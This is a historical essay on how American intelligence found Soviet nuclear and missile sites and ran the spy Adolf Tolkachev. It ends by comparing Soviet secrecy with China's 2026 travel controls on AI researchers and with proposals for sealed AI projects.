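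The station looked like a site near Tomsk that American planes had photographed the year before. The film gave no dimensions, but analysts had measured the reactor building in the aerial photographs and could use it as a scale. They followed windows, beams and an air vent from one picture to the next until they reached the reactor itself. It was 37 feet across and held 2,100 fuel rods a little over 8 inches apart. That spacing was close to what they expected in a graphite reactor running on natural uranium, the type the United States used to make plutonium. Lowenhaupt also counted the cooling towers and concluded that the station produced electricity less efficiently than the Soviet delegation claimed. The Americans decided that it was a plutonium plant that sold electricity made from its waste heat. It belonged to the closed city of Seversk.

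### The discovery of Tyuratam

American intelligence first learned of the missile range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, from radio intercepts. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) reconstructs the search from declassified papers. In 1955 listening stations picked up traffic about construction there and at Klyuchi, on the Kamchatka peninsula. The intercepts mentioned railways, power and water systems, and huge amounts of concrete. Analysts suggested that rockets would take off from Tyuratam and that instruments at Klyuchi would track the end of their flight. They thought the Soviet Union might test an intercontinental missile or launch a satellite within a year, and it did both.

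Other sources were of little help. The returned German missile engineers had never worked on Korolev's R-7. An American radar in Turkey tracked more than 500 launches between 1955 and 1964, but they came from the older range at Kapustin Yar, near Stalingrad.

The intercepts did not give Tyuratam's exact position. On 5 August 1957 the CIA sent a U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, to look for it. The pilot followed the railway lines east of the Aral Sea, according to a CIA history of the programme (1992). He found the range but passed to one side of it, so his photographs showed it at an angle and in little detail.

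Another U-2 flew directly over the range on 28 August, a week after the first successful R-7 test. CIA's *Tyura Tam Missile Test Facility Kazakh Republic, USSR* (1957) describes the photographs, which showed four railway spurs leading to a launch platform above a pit 150 feet deep, inside a triple fence with guard towers. Analysts traced a water pipe for 17 nautical miles from the river. They found only one finished launch pad, but concluded that the site was ready for launches.

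Dino Brugioni, who prepared briefings on the photographs for President Eisenhower, named the site Tyuratam after a railway stop he found on a German map from the Second World War. He writes in *The Tyuratam Enigma* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984) that others wanted to name it after one of two larger towns, each more than forty miles away.

The United States now knew where the rockets took off but had no equipment that could track them from there. It learned of the first successful missile test from the Soviet news agency, and of the next from a remark Nikita Khrushchev made to a French politician. American officials also learned of Sputnik's launch in October from its announcement. Later that autumn, intercepts revealed practice countdowns and transport flights to the range, but analysts often could not tell whether to expect a satellite, a missile test or another rehearsal.

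### What aerial photographs could and could not show

A U-2's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, so planners needed to know roughly where a site was before they sent a plane. For the enrichment plant near Tomsk, they relied on a German prisoner's account and traces of uranium on a fur hat, according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*. The prisoner, a tailor, had worked north of the city in 1949. He had seen some 12,000 prisoners arrive within eight days to work in a fenced area, and his supervisor had told him it was for an atomic plant. The hat belonged to an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. American laboratories found that the uranium on it was slightly enriched in uranium-235. The uranium contained no detectable uranium-236, which forms in reactors and explosions, so it had probably come from an enrichment plant.

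Lowenhaupt chose the tailor's fenced area as the target. A U-2 photographed it in clear weather in August 1957, and the photographs showed a complex of about 40 square miles, with enrichment buildings, reactors and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium. Another flight that month passed over the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, four hours before a half-megaton explosion. The planners had estimated the site's position by averaging the earthquake readings from five earlier tests, and did not know that another test was imminent.

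Analysts could not tell from photographs how long the buildings at Tomsk had been working, which they needed to know to estimate how much material had accumulated. A former construction soldier who defected in 1958 supplied many of the dates. Cloud completely hid the closed city near Krasnoyarsk, and its reactors were inside a mountain.

It was also hard to prove that something did not exist. In early 1960 the US Air Force insisted that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 long-range missiles. The Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any, because none had appeared in U-2 photographs. But the U-2s had photographed only part of the country, so Eisenhower approved more flights to look for launch sites.

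On 1 May 1960, Francis Gary Powers flew a U-2 over Tyuratam and headed for the Urals, on a route that included Kyshtym. A Soviet missile shot him down near Sverdlovsk. Bukharin misdates the flight to 1961 and calls it the first over the Ozersk plutonium complex in almost 15 years. That may also be wrong, since Lowenhaupt says cloud hid the complex from the U-2 that photographed Novouralsk in July 1959.

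The United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union, but within four months it had a working photographic satellite. Satellites could cover far more ground and return to the same site without risking a pilot. By late 1961, their photographs had shown that the Air Force was badly wrong. Analysts also used them for older questions, including the Urals power network, which CIA photo interpreters studied again in 1961. Like the U-2, though, satellites could photograph only the outside of buildings.

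### Soviet countermeasures and false maps

The nuclear ministry protected its communications well. Its sites mostly contacted Moscow by telephone or teletype, over landlines and microwave links that American stations could not easily intercept, and couriers carried the most sensitive production figures. This may be why accounts of Tyuratam mention radio intercepts much more than accounts of the nuclear cities do, although many of the intercepts are still classified. At test sites, crews worked on bombs under a tent. In 1973 the government set up a State Technical Commission to coordinate such measures.

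The KGB claimed in a textbook that by the early 1950s it had made it so hard to slip agents into the Soviet Union that Western services had to rely on diplomats, tourists and visiting scientists. This is the KGB's own account, but the American turn to planes and satellites suggests it was largely true. In 1967 the KGB reported catching a technician from a nuclear ministry site who had tried to pass on secrets.

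The best-known Western agent of the period was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. His official job involved meeting foreign businessmen and scientists, which gave him an excuse for contacts that would have ruined an engineer from a closed city. In 1961 and 1962 he photographed thousands of pages of military documents for the British and Americans, including some on missiles and nuclear matters. KGB surveillance of British and Canadian diplomats led to his exposure, and he was shot in 1963. Penkovsky could supply manuals and report what generals were saying, which no satellite could do. But unlike the radar engineer Adolf Tolkachev, a later agent, he did not work in a weapons laboratory.

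Soviet mapmakers left some secret places out and misrepresented others. When Tyuratam eventually appeared on a map, they drew it as a hamlet, although it was a large town. From 1961 the government called the launch site there Baikonur, after a settlement about 200 miles away, even though it knew that U-2s had photographed the site. In 1988 the country's chief cartographer admitted that officials had falsified public maps for about fifty years, moving rivers and roads.

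The false maps caused the Americans some trouble in the 1950s, when a small error could make a U-2 miss its target. One CIA official distrusted the maps so much that he wanted to define targets by landmarks a pilot could see. But deletions could also help analysts find secret sites. By 1952 an official Soviet list had dropped every administrative centre in one area north of Krasnoyarsk, and analysts who compared the editions could see where to look. The false maps mainly misled Soviet citizens once satellites could photograph the whole country.

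### The score by 1965

Bukharin finds that by 1965 the United States had identified every centre that produced plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons. It had also found the weapons laboratory at Sarov, the warhead assembly plants at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny, and the component factory at Zarechny.

The CIA may not have known about the factories and institutes in Moscow, Sverdlovsk, Novosibirsk and Gorky that made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. From above, they looked like any other factory or office. Fences kept people out of the closed towns in the forest, but also made those towns easier for photo interpreters to find. Work that did not need a reactor or a huge power supply could be easier to hide in a big city, at a site identified only by a mailbox number.

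### How the centrifuges stayed hidden

The most serious known failure was at Novouralsk, a site the Americans had already found. The Soviet Union was replacing gaseous diffusion there with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall. A pilot plant started in 1957, the first part of a much larger plant followed in 1962, and the whole of the larger plant was working by 1964. On 16 July that year, an American intelligence estimate called significant production by centrifuge "unlikely". It based this judgment on the size of the diffusion plants, apparently assuming that a country with so much diffusion capacity would not have built a second system.

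German scientists who returned from the Soviet Union in 1955 told the Americans that Germans had worked on centrifuges there. They also said that nobody had put the method into practice. This was true when they left secret work in 1952, but they could not have known about a pilot plant that opened in 1957. Lowenhaupt was still repeating the claim that nobody had used the method in about 1967.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer on the centrifuge team, patented the design in the West after his return, though the Soviet engineers considered it their own invention. Nikolai Sinev, their chief centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that the nuclear leadership chose "to keep quiet" because a protest would have revealed Soviet interest in the machine. The silence was consistent with what the Americans already believed.

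There was also little for them to see. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does, so Reeves's method would have badly underestimated their output. The new plant was inside a complex that already had large buildings and heavy power lines, so anyone who noticed construction there could easily explain it as work on the existing facilities.

American experts understood this danger, at least in other countries. In March 1964, four months before the mistaken estimate, Levin, Powers and Von Halle examined how a country without nuclear weapons might use centrifuges (*Nth Power Evaluation*, 1964). Their employer, the company that ran Oak Ridge, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, according to the National Security Archive. By then the United States had been trying for several years to stop the technology from spreading.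 It evidently did not apply the same reasoning to the Soviet Union, which had more experience with centrifuges than anyone.

The concealment also harmed the Soviet Union. Sinev said that hiding the new plants for more than thirty years had meant losing the patent, and another participant said that the ban on patenting abroad did enormous economic damage and hurt morale. It is unclear how much the Soviet Union gained from the secrecy. American estimates of its enriched uranium would have been uncertain anyway, and a rival that underestimates an arsenal is not necessarily easier to deter.

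## Adolf Tolkachev, the engineer who photographed radar secrets

The United States relied on Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a secret institute in Moscow, to learn what was inside Soviet radars, which satellites could not show. He copied the institute's documents for the CIA from 1979 to 1985, mostly at home during his lunch break.

Royden's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003) tells the story from the CIA's operational files. The journalist David Hoffman tells it at greater length in *The Billion Dollar Spy* (2015). Hoffman explains in *Selected CIA Cables* that the agency declassified 944 pages for the book and blacked out sensitive passages, but did not review the manuscript. Both writers know the institute's security rules mainly from what Tolkachev told the CIA.

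### The engineer and his motives

Tolkachev had worked at the institute since 1954 and called himself a "leading systems designer". He shared an open office with 24 other people. His basic salary was 250 roubles a month, and a 40 percent bonus for secret work brought it to 350, almost three times the Soviet average. His wife Natalia was an antenna engineer at the same institute. They lived with their son on the ninth floor of a building about 400 metres from the American embassy.

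Natalia's mother had been executed in 1938, and her father had spent years in a labour camp. Tolkachev told the CIA more than once that this was a key reason for his spying. Mark Harrison considers family history a poor test of loyalty in clearance checks, though it would have correctly marked Tolkachev as a risk. But so many Soviet families had suffered under Stalin that barring all their members would have kept many loyal engineers out of the institutes.

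Reading Solzhenitsyn also influenced him. He thought of posting leaflets but decided they would achieve nothing. He ruled out contact with dissidents because he had a top-secret clearance and expected the authorities to isolate or kill him at "the slightest suspicion". His clearance also gave him access to secrets that he could offer instead.

### Why the CIA kept him waiting

In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to the head of the CIA's Moscow station at a petrol station for diplomats, asked in English whether he was an American, and left a note on the car seat. CIA headquarters forbade a reply. The KGB often sent false volunteers, known as "dangles", to identify CIA officers and learn their methods, and Tolkachev had given no name and no sign that he knew any secrets. The incoming US secretary of state was also about to visit Moscow, and the new administration did not want an incident.

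Tolkachev came back twice in February, and again in May, when he banged on the station chief's car. In December he gave a letter, including two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft, to someone he had seen getting out of an American car near a market. The new station chief, Gardner Hathaway, wanted to meet him, but headquarters refused again in January 1978 because the Soviet government had just expelled an American official and the agency did not want to lose another officer.

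In February the Pentagon told the CIA that it badly wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics. Tolkachev also found a safe way to identify himself. He wrote down all but the last two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding the missing digits on two pieces of plywood while Hathaway's wife drove past. On 1 March he handed over 11 pages of notes that included his name and employer, and the CIA telephoned him four days later.

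CIA headquarters still wanted to test Tolkachev by post. Three letters from him in secret writing reached the CIA in September. Soviet censors had apparently opened all three but missed the hidden text. An officer finally met him on New Year's Day 1979, when the CIA expected the KGB to be less watchful. The KGB did not know he existed, but its use of false volunteers had delayed a real one for nearly two years.

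### Meetings and money

Hoffman counts 21 meetings on the streets of Moscow over six years and says surveillance never detected any of them. CIA officers spent hours making sure nobody was following them. John Guilsher, the first to meet Tolkachev, once left the embassy disguised as someone else, then changed into Russian working clothes and splashed himself with vodka. Later officers sometimes jumped from a slow-moving car just after a turn, and a pop-up dummy took their place in the seat. The CIA would have preferred to use hidden packages instead of meetings, but Tolkachev argued that an officer had to escape surveillance either way, and that somebody might find a package and trace it to him.

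Tolkachev first asked for a sum "in six figures", then explained that he had meant six zeroes. He later admitted that this was unrealistic and said he wanted proof that the CIA valued his work. In 1980 they agreed on a yearly salary equal to the US president's, with later increases. The CIA would hold most of it for him at 8.75 percent interest, and by the end of 1983 the account had passed a million dollars. He also asked for medicines, razor blades, and rock music and drawing pens for his son. He wanted to give some of the money to the families of persecuted dissidents, but apparently nobody found a safe way to do it.

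The CIA worried that Tolkachev would attract attention by spending too much. He did acquire a car and a dacha (a country house), which he had said he did not want. No one seems to have asked how he could afford them, and he and his wife could probably have explained both purchases by their two good salaries.

### How he got documents past the library and the gate

The institute had its own rules for enforcing the general controls on secret papers. It also kept its photocopiers locked up, as Hoffman explains in NPR's *From Blueprints To Betrayal* (2015). This prevented unauthorized photocopying, but Tolkachev photographed documents instead.

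In 1979 staff could borrow any number of secret documents from the library, as long as they returned them the same day. At lunchtime Tolkachev hid documents under his coat and walked 20 minutes home. While his wife was at work and his son at school, he photographed the pages with a Pentax camera clamped to the back of a chair, then took them back. An earlier miniature camera from the CIA had produced almost nothing readable. With the Pentax he delivered more than 150 rolls of film in October and December. He took fewer papers in summer because light clothes hid less. The rule itself was flawed because it required only that documents be returned by evening. Neither account mentions guards searching people at the gate.

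In December 1979 the institute began requiring people who borrowed secret documents to leave their building passes at the library. They could not get out of the building without a pass, so Tolkachev could now photograph documents only at work, in the men's toilet, with miniature cameras that needed more light than he had.

This rule was well designed but lasted only about two months. Most of the staff were women, and many shopped at lunchtime, when the library was closed and they could not exchange their documents for their passes. They complained, and the institute dropped the rule in February 1980. It could probably have kept the rule by having a librarian on duty over lunch. In June Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls, his largest delivery.

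The institute had restored the rule by November 1981. CIA technicians were already trying to forge a second pass, so that Tolkachev could leave one at the library and show the other at the gate. They had trouble matching the colour of the cover, so in March 1982 he tore a piece off his real pass as a sample. Meanwhile, he sometimes asked the library for his pass back while he still had a document, saying his boss was reading it. By December 1982 he had used the forged pass successfully. It worked because nobody checked whether a person walking out of the gate had already left a pass at the library.

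By that December the institute had changed the system again. All but a few senior people had to hand in their pass when they left the building and ask for it by number when they returned. The new passes looked different, so the forgery was useless. Staff also needed written permission to go out during working hours, except at lunch. This was the best of the institute's controls, but it did little to stop people from carrying things in. Tolkachev brought his Pentax to work three days in a row before he had a chance to photograph the new pass at his desk. He still delivered more than a dozen rolls of film in March 1983 and about as many in April.

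Tolkachev was most afraid of the library's sign-out card, which listed every secret document he had borrowed. Many had nothing to do with his job, because he was trying to answer the CIA's questions. He also needed written permission from other institutes to borrow their papers. He warned the CIA that the KGB would identify him from the card as soon as it suspected a leak. In October 1980 he gave the CIA a card to copy, and the following March he replaced his own with a forged one that listed far fewer documents.

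The card was a good way to trace a leak, but it could prevent one only if somebody read it. Apparently no one asked why a radar designer needed so many papers from outside his field. The forgery protected Tolkachev only partly, since the other institutes had presumably kept their own records of what they had let him see.

None of these rules could stop him from remembering what he read. He brought 91 pages of handwritten notes with formulas and diagrams to the first meeting, and kept writing notes until the end.

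### The security inquiry of 1983

In April 1983, security staff at the institute urgently asked for a list of everyone who knew about a new target-recognition system for a fighter aircraft. Tolkachev had given the CIA information on it the month before. He took the next day off, drove to his dacha, and burned his spy equipment, along with the books and money the CIA had given him. On the way back he threw the charred metal parts out of the car. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him, because he expected the KGB to arrest him in the boss's office.

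Nothing happened. The CIA learned of the inquiry only in November, after five attempts to meet had failed. It replied that it had not sent his report to anyone outside the agency until June, so no leak could have caused the inquiry. As Royden points out, this did not account for a possible leak from inside the CIA.

If the investigators suspected a leak, their inquiry failed. They should have had Tolkachev's name on their list, and they could have compared the names with borrowing records at several institutes. But it is not known what prompted the inquiry, and they may have been looking for something much less serious than a spy.

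It reduced what he could copy. He stopped taking documents home, and in April 1984 he delivered only 96 frames of film, compared with perhaps 7,000 on the 200 rolls of June 1980, assuming the usual 36 to a roll. The institute was only partly responsible, because Tolkachev had destroyed his Pentax and the CIA, worried for his safety, refused to replace it. He asked for a new one at each of his last two meetings. He had taken his last pictures, of papers on fighters planned for the 1990s, in a toilet on a cloudy day, and they were unreadable.

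### What the documents were worth

Tolkachev passed on designs and test results for aircraft radars, weapons-aiming systems and surface-to-air missiles, often before the equipment was in service. This let American engineers work on countermeasures years earlier than usual.

The estimates of the material's value came from the organisations that used it. At a seminar in May 1979, military representatives said it had saved them up to five years of research and development. A Defense Department memorandum that December reported that the US Air Force had completely changed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its fighters. A CIA memorandum of July 1980 predicted that the information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered the spying, because they would need that long to replace the equipment.

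The Air Force estimated that Tolkachev had saved it about $2 billion in research and development. This is the best-known figure for his value, and it lies behind the title of Hoffman's book, *The Billion Dollar Spy*. In a review of the book, Dujmovic (2016) dates the estimate to mid-1980 in one place and to 1982 in another. Neither the review nor Royden's history shows how the Air Force calculated it. Any such figure depends on a guess about what the Air Force would have built without the documents, so it is better evidence of how pleased the Air Force was than of the exact amount saved.

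Hoffman also points to air combat in the 1990s. American fighters shot down 39 Iraqi aircraft in 1991 without a loss to Iraq's Soviet-built MiGs, and the fighting in the Balkans brought the tally to 48 to zero. Hoffman treats Tolkachev's information as one of many causes. These results don't justify a much stronger claim, since the American pilots were also much better trained and supported.

The change of plan for the fighter electronics is more convincing, because it was a specific decision that officials recorded at the time. A Pentagon task force also kept working through his material until about 1990, five years after his arrest.

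### Betrayed from inside the CIA

Tolkachev's institute never caught him. In early 1983 the CIA was training a new officer, Edward Lee Howard, to handle him in Moscow, and told Howard about the operation. Howard had trouble in a routine security review that included a lie detector test, and the agency dismissed him in April. He took it badly, drinking heavily and making harassing calls to the CIA's Moscow station.

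The KGB officer Vitaly Yurchenko, who defected in 1985, told the Americans that a former CIA employee had met the KGB in Austria in September 1984. The employee, Howard, reportedly met the KGB again in Vienna in April 1985. Royden has little doubt that Howard betrayed Tolkachev at one of these meetings, but cannot tell which. Howard may have forgotten Tolkachev's name and workplace, or held back his best secret until he knew what the KGB would pay. Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer who began selling secrets that spring, also named Tolkachev, so Tolkachev would probably not have lasted much longer even without Howard's betrayal.

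The CIA had its own compartmentation rules, but it had a practical reason to tell several officers about Tolkachev. The KGB followed them so closely that any one of them might be unable to reach a meeting. Telling Howard before he had passed his security review was harder to justify.

On 5 June 1985 Tolkachev opened a window in his flat, the signal that he could meet, but his CIA contact noticed heavy surveillance and turned back. The KGB arrested Tolkachev on 9 June, according to the CIA (2008). The window was open again on 13 June, presumably on the KGB's orders. This time the contact reached the meeting place, where more than a dozen KGB men jumped out of the bushes and seized him. He was carrying five miniature cameras, drawing pens for Tolkachev's son, and an envelope of roubles. The Soviet authorities expelled the contact, and they executed Tolkachev on 24 September 1986.

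### Was Tolkachev a KGB invention?

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, thinks Tolkachev worked for the KGB all along. If so, the stories about forged passes and lunchtime photography could be fiction and would be no evidence of how well the institute's controls worked.

In a letter to The Washington Times, Fischer (2015) calls Tolkachev a figment of "the KGB's creation and the CIA's imagination". The letter relies on a 1999 memoir by Rem Krasilnikov, the general who ran the KGB's false volunteers. Asked who had betrayed Tolkachev, Krasilnikov answered with the saying that it is impossible to find a black cat in a dark room, especially when there is no cat. Fischer also finds the name Adolf suspicious, and cites a KGB claim from 1990 that the first thing Tolkachev asked for was *Mein Kampf*.

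These arguments are weak. Krasilnikov had good reason to tease the CIA and to avoid naming the KGB's real sources. Tolkachev was born in 1927, six years before Hitler came to power, so his parents may have meant nothing by the name. According to Royden, Tolkachev did ask for *Mein Kampf*, but only in 1983, along with a Bible, Golda Meir's memoirs and a book by Solzhenitsyn.

Fischer had earlier argued that Tolkachev worked too far from his flat to go home and photograph documents at lunchtime. This was a better objection because someone could check it. Dujmovic, also a former CIA historian, replies that Hoffman, a former Moscow correspondent, showed that the trip was easy.

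A Soviet record published by the National Security Archive (2016) is the strongest evidence against Fischer's theory. KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov told a closed Politburo meeting on 25 September 1986 that Tolkachev had been executed the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev remarked that the Americans had paid Tolkachev generously, and Chebrikov said he had given them very important military secrets, according to the fuller text in Bukovsky Archive's *Political Prisoners & State criminals* (2016). If Fischer were right, the KGB would have lied to its own political leaders about an execution, for no obvious benefit.

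Gorbachev also said that investigators had found two million roubles on Tolkachev. The payments Royden describes come to only a few hundred thousand, and Tolkachev had burned some of that money. Royden does not list every payment, and the KGB may have exaggerated the sum or counted the money held in America. The discrepancy casts doubt on Gorbachev's figure, but it gives little reason to doubt that Tolkachev was executed.

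Fischer's broader warning about double agents is more convincing. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, he counts nearly 100 false CIA recruits in Cuba, East Germany, the Soviet Union and later Russia. Former intelligence chiefs have admitted the Cuban and East German failures. In a passage quoted by Chris Intel Corner's *Well that was fast…* (2016), Fischer compares Tolkachev with another supposed radar spy, codenamed EASTBOUND, whom Soviet and East German sources have confirmed as a double agent. The CIA's confidence in Tolkachev therefore proves little by itself. The agreement between his documents and American intercepts also proves little, since a double agent can pass on true information. But if Tolkachev was a double agent, the KGB would have had to give away an enormous amount of true information about weapons that were still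 years from service.

### How rare were spies like him?

A table in the KGB's *About Some Results of Preventive-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (1975) lists 55 people punished for espionage between 1959 and 1974, or three or four a year. Another 90 were punished for revealing secrets or losing secret documents. The table lists 2,240 for treason, but Soviet law also treated fleeing abroad as treason. According to the Bukovsky Archive's *KGB report* (2016), the KGB charged 57 people with "especially dangerous" state crimes in 1985, the year of Tolkachev's arrest. That category included anti-Soviet agitation as well as spying.

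These numbers are tiny for a country where so many people had clearances, but they include only people who were caught. Tolkachev spied for more than six years without appearing in any such count. Still, the CIA had so few agents in Moscow that it took one engineer's requests for pens and cassettes seriously, which suggests that undetected spies were also rare.

In its report on 1967, the KGB (1968) accused three people of contacting foreigners to pass on secrets. One was Malyshev, a technician at a "special" installation of Minsredmash, the nuclear ministry, and the other two were from foreign trade organisations. The KGB found them while watching suspected foreign intelligence officers. It did not credit the security staff at their workplaces or say whether Malyshev lived in a closed city. His case resembles Tolkachev's, except that the KGB noticed Malyshev when he tried to make contact.

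### Would a closed city have stopped him?

Making contact would have been much harder from Arzamas-16. Tolkachev spent "hours and hours" walking around Moscow looking for diplomatic cars, and often went back to the same car without finding a safe moment to approach. He could do this because he lived near the embassy. A resident of a closed city might have visited Moscow on holiday or for work, but would have struggled to make seven approaches in fourteen months and then attend 21 meetings. The earlier spy Oleg Penkovsky travelled abroad for work, which few weapons designers did.

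The fence would have done much less to stop the copying, because people in closed cities also went home from guarded laboratories to private flats, where a camera would have worked just as well. The censors might have caught a letter to a foreign address, but those who opened Tolkachev's three letters missed the secret writing.

Moving the radar institute to a closed city would also have meant moving thousands of people, or replacing those who refused to leave Moscow. The institute could more easily have searched people at the gate, kept the library open at lunchtime, and asked why Tolkachev was borrowing so much. These measures could have prevented most of the photography that made him so valuable, though he could still have written down what he remembered.

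## Restricting AI researchers today: China's travel controls and plans for sealed projects

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its leading AI researchers, though they still live in ordinary cities and work in private jobs. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) reports that some researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, known for capable models that anyone can download, now need government approval to travel abroad. The requirement applies to people doing advanced AI work whom the government considers strategically important. They include startup founders and executives as well as researchers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

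Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, wrote the same day that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The report is still believable because Beijing had long restricted travel by executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking top engineers to hand over their passports. But Ghosh's summary of the same Bloomberg report mentions only the need for approval, so it is unclear how common this form of enforcement is.

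On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives need approval even for short trips, according to Newtalk's Taiwanese account of the report, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026). The rule may not apply to every restricted person's family. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said that officials had already told several specialists about the rule, and the government plans to add more people over time.

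The family rule makes most sense as a way to ensure that executives come back, since their children presumably know nothing about training language models. Soviet controls also affected relatives, who could lose their clearances when a family member applied to emigrate.

### What the published law allows

China's State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, is a separate set of exit rules. Newspapers often discuss it together with the approval requirement, but the two work differently. Article 4 of the official text, Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules and may have endangered the country's industrial or technological security. In answers transcribed by Xinhua, officials gave as the reason cases in which people left improperly and then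 illegally moved technology abroad.

A researcher at DeepSeek who has broken no rule does not meet that test. A law firm's analysis, *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), also finds that the order does not create a general requirement to get approval before leaving. The requirement Bloomberg describes must therefore have another basis, perhaps unpublished instructions or the broader national security powers in China's main exit law.

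CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises exporters, reads Article 4 more broadly. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*, it says it thinks the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has violated an export rule. It mentions the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company that the American firm Meta had agreed to buy. In March 2026, news reports said the authorities had barred him from leaving China. But the technology clause requires both a violation and a possible danger, which favours the narrower reading.

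Officials have also played down the order's reach. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the immigration administration says the rules place no new controls on ordinary citizens. That may well be true, but it does not address the approval requirement for AI specialists.

The order resembles the old Soviet refusals in two ways. First, Article 4 sets no time limit for the technology ban, although it limits exit bans for immigration offences and for crimes committed abroad to between six months and three years. Second, Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but lets them say nothing if an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of such a ban only at the airport.

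On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of controlled technologies. This would also widen the technology ban. The proposal would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. But according to Xinhua's transcript of the ministry's answers, companies would get almost immediate approval to release AI technology as open source, do joint research using foreign resources, or have their chips made abroad. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet without an export licence.

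China restricts its researchers more strictly than much of the work they produce, whereas Soviet officials controlled both. This may be because a published model does not contain everything its makers know, such as which experiments failed and how they fixed a training run that went wrong. A researcher named Li, quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), calls this knowledge "the tacit layer" and thinks it stops spreading when people cannot travel.

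Chinese investment rules that took effect on 1 July also limit companies' freedom to send technical staff abroad. Officials had grown more concerned about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, a purchase Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo.

### Recruitment and departures

There is little evidence yet on whether the controls keep researchers in China or encourage them to leave. The best figures mostly describe the years before 2026, when the share of top AI researchers working in China was already rising. A study by the think tank Carnegie China, reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, found that this share rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent.

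China has also attracted researchers at DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) traced the careers of people who had contributed to the company's research. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had returned to China.

*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) gives figures that seem to show the opposite. Of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there. But the two studies selected different people, since anyone in DeepSeek's author lists had already chosen to work with a Chinese company, while the other group had already settled in America. Both findings can be true, and neither supports the idea that most Chinese researchers would leave China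 if they could.

This suggests the travel controls aren't needed to keep the workforce as a whole. They may be aimed at a smaller group, since losing a handful of people who know how to train the best models could matter much more than losing hundreds of average engineers.

The controls could still do harm by prompting people to leave earlier. Bloomberg suggested that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying and going abroad early in their careers. A student choosing between a first job in Hangzhou and one in California is not yet restricted, but the possibility of being restricted later is a reason to choose California. Something similar may have happened in Novosibirsk, where three young scientists left the hypersonics institute after their senior colleagues were arrested.

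China already had difficulty recruiting foreigners. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had gone the other way. To attract foreigners, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants. The technology clause of Order 841 applies only to Chinese citizens, but CISTEC notes that under the main exit law, China might also stop foreigners who break export rules from leaving.

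### Plans for sealed AI projects

Some American writers have imagined much stricter isolation. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location. He also called for data centres cut off from outside networks, constant monitoring of staff, and much less freedom for them to leave. His model was the Manhattan Project, but most of these conditions also resemble those in Arzamas-16.

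*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, focuses more on whether such a project could be protected at all. The Harrises warn that existing American data centres are vulnerable to theft and sabotage and depend on parts made in China. Isolating the researchers would not protect a project from hidden faults in those parts. The Harrises also describe a kind of attack that could cost about $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more.

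*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes a Chinese version of a closed city. In the scenario, the government brings the country's AI companies together in mid-2026 and builds a "Centralized Development Zone" beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a giant data centre and secure housing for researchers, who are eventually supposed to move in. The Chinese project remains behind, and in early 2027 its spies steal the leading American model with help from an insider.

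The scenario is a forecast in story form, so it cannot show that such a zone would work. Real events have so far been milder, since Bloomberg's 2026 reports describe people who need permission to travel but no relocations. The story's point that sealing a laboratory can prevent losses but doesn't produce ideas does fit the Soviet record. KB-11's isolation protected its work, but a large part of its first bomb design came from Klaus Fuchs in the rival project.

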